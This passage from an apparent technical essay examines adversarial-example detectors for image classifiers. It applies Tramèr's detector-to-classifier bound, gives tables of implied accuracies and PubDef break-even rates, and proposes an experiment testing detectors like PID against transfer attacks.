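To compare published detectors with classifiers, he bounds the total error by adding the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors. One detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at half the perturbation size. The best classifier he knew of had 10% at that size. Of 14 detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best available. The table gives the results for four familiar detectors.

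| Detector and dataset | Largest change | Implied accuracy at half that change | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, handwritten digits | Total length 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel value | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | Total length 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd*, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | At least 66% | 79% |

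The first three results probably mean the detectors' original tests were too weak. Most of those tests used fixed attacks, which can't show robustness in the worst case.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though the detector's accuracy on normal images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. Letting a model refuse inputs can therefore up to double the perturbation size it withstands, even against the strongest attacker. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier in his comparison without extra data had about 79% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255. A detector with 79% accuracy at 8/255 would therefore be no surprise, but one with 90% would imply a breakthrough in classification.

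This reasoning doesn't apply to a detector tested only on transferred examples. The proof requires the detector to be right about whatever accepted input the search finds, and that input might be one that no transfer attack would produce. PID can therefore have a high AUC on transferred examples without implying a robust classifier, so Tramèr's result is no reason to doubt that AUC. But the AUC doesn't guarantee protection against a new surrogate or an attacker who targets the detector.

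### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test a detector for single images on a model trained against transferred examples, such as PubDef. Gao and colleagues used a naturally trained target and left further combinations of attack and defence to later work. Han and colleagues adversarially trained their CIFAR-10 target on PGD examples generated from the target itself. Chen and colleagues combined a monitor with black-box adversarial training, but their monitor can't detect a transferred image from that image alone.

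PubDef's published results show how good a detector would have to be to be worth adding. The table assumes that the false alarm rate is 1%, that attacks and normal inputs are equally common, and that refusing a correct answer is as bad as giving a wrong one.

| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Error under the worst attack | Normal accuracy lost to the detector | Share of errors it must catch to break even |
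|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 11.4% | 0.96 points | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 49.2% | 0.76 points | 1.5% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 37.0% | 0.79 points | 2.1% |

These requirements rise quickly as attacks become rarer. If one input in 100 is an attack, even a detector that caught every error under attack would not break even on any of the three datasets, unless an error is worse than a refusal.

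A useful experiment would use PubDef models as targets, with naturally trained and ordinary adversarially trained models for comparison. It would proceed as follows:

1. Fit PID, EPS-AD and a reconstruction detector to each target, and include refusal of low-confidence answers as a cheap baseline. Set every threshold on normal images, at false alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%.
2. Run PubDef's 264 transfer attacks, then add surrogates outside its assumptions: a private model trained on the target's answers, a separate PubDef model, and an ensemble that includes PID's second model.
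3. For each attack, record the shares of images that the system classifies correctly, refuses and misclassifies. Report the attack with the highest undetected error for each combination of target and detector.
4. Run the same attacks on PID's second model alone, and on an average of its outputs with the target's.

PID might suit PubDef better than it suited the adversarially trained VGG19, because PubDef keeps its accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images. If a PubDef model with 96.1% accuracy were paired with a transformer with 98.35% accuracy, both would label at least 94.4% of normal images correctly. Adding the second model would therefore lose few correct answers, and the fourth step would show whether the two models together protect better than either alone.
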